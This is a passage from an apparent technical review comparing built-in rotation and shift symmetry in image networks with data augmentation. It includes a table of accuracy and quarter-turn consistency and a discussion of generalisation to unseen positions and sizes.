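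The theory would also predict the largest gains where the data have the most symmetry, but Hölzl and colleagues did not find this. The gain was 27.9 points on aircraft photographs, which are nearly always upright, and 1.9 on microscope slides of tissue, which have no right way up. The slide dataset is the largest and the aircraft dataset one of the smallest, so dataset size may explain the difference. The modified network could also use orientation, because its output layer had separate weights for the four orientations.

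That freedom has a cost, which appears when the test pictures are turned by 90 degrees:

| Network, trained from scratch | Average accuracy, pictures as taken | Same answer after a quarter-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 66% |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 49.5% | 90% |
| Rotation built in, separate output weights | 67.5% | 69% |
| Rotation built in, invariant output | 62.5% | 100% by design |

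The most accurate network was barely more stable than the ordinary one, because its output layer was not invariant. Training on rotated copies provided much of the stability but reduced accuracy, since the network had to learn to recognise sideways pictures that the accuracy test never included. Only the invariant output guaranteed stability, and it was five points less accurate than the separate weights.

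Both versions of ConvNeXt are convolutional, so the study does not measure the benefit of sharing weights across positions. When trained from scratch, the modified network kept its lead on other image collections, but those tests changed the source of the images and did not isolate the effect of position or size.

### Positions and sizes outside the training range

There is a strong case for relying on large datasets when the inputs are photographs. A collection of hundreds of millions of pictures shows objects nearly everywhere in the frame and at many sizes, and random cropping adds more variation, so few test pictures fall outside the range of positions and sizes seen in training. The network can even apply what it has learned to new objects, as when Biscione and Bowers' pretrained networks learned items in one place and recognised them across the canvas. Building in more symmetry may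 not improve accuracy on such photographs, and Hölzl and colleagues' results after pretraining suggest that it can reduce it.

The argument against relying on data is that data and augmentation teach a network to respond consistently only over the shifts, sizes and kinds of picture they cover. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, argue that standard vision transformers need massive data to learn symmetries and still have no guarantee of them. They build one that is equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections by design, as the alias-free transformers are for shifts. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested augmentation on scenes where each object changes size independently. Training on such scenes made networks more consistent, but not reliably so, even after further training that penalised inconsistent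 answers. Training on shifted copies was also unreliable in Chaman and Dokmanić's test, where its effect shrank on upside-down pictures.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for scale concerns accuracy at familiar positions and sizes. This includes the results from Neyshabur's and d'Ascoli and colleagues' networks, the comparisons of transformers with ResNets, and the main results on built-in rotation. Of the experiments cited for scale, only Liu and colleagues' withheld positions, by keeping one quadrant out of training. Plain convolution failed there because the task does not commute with shifts, so convolution's guarantee did not apply.

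Training data can cover changes in position more easily than increases in length, because a fully connected network has no weights for the extra pixels of a larger image, however many images it trains on. This seldom matters for photographs, which are usually still recognisable when shrunk to the training size. Shrinking a long recording, a string of bits or a large maze in the same way would destroy details the answer depends on.
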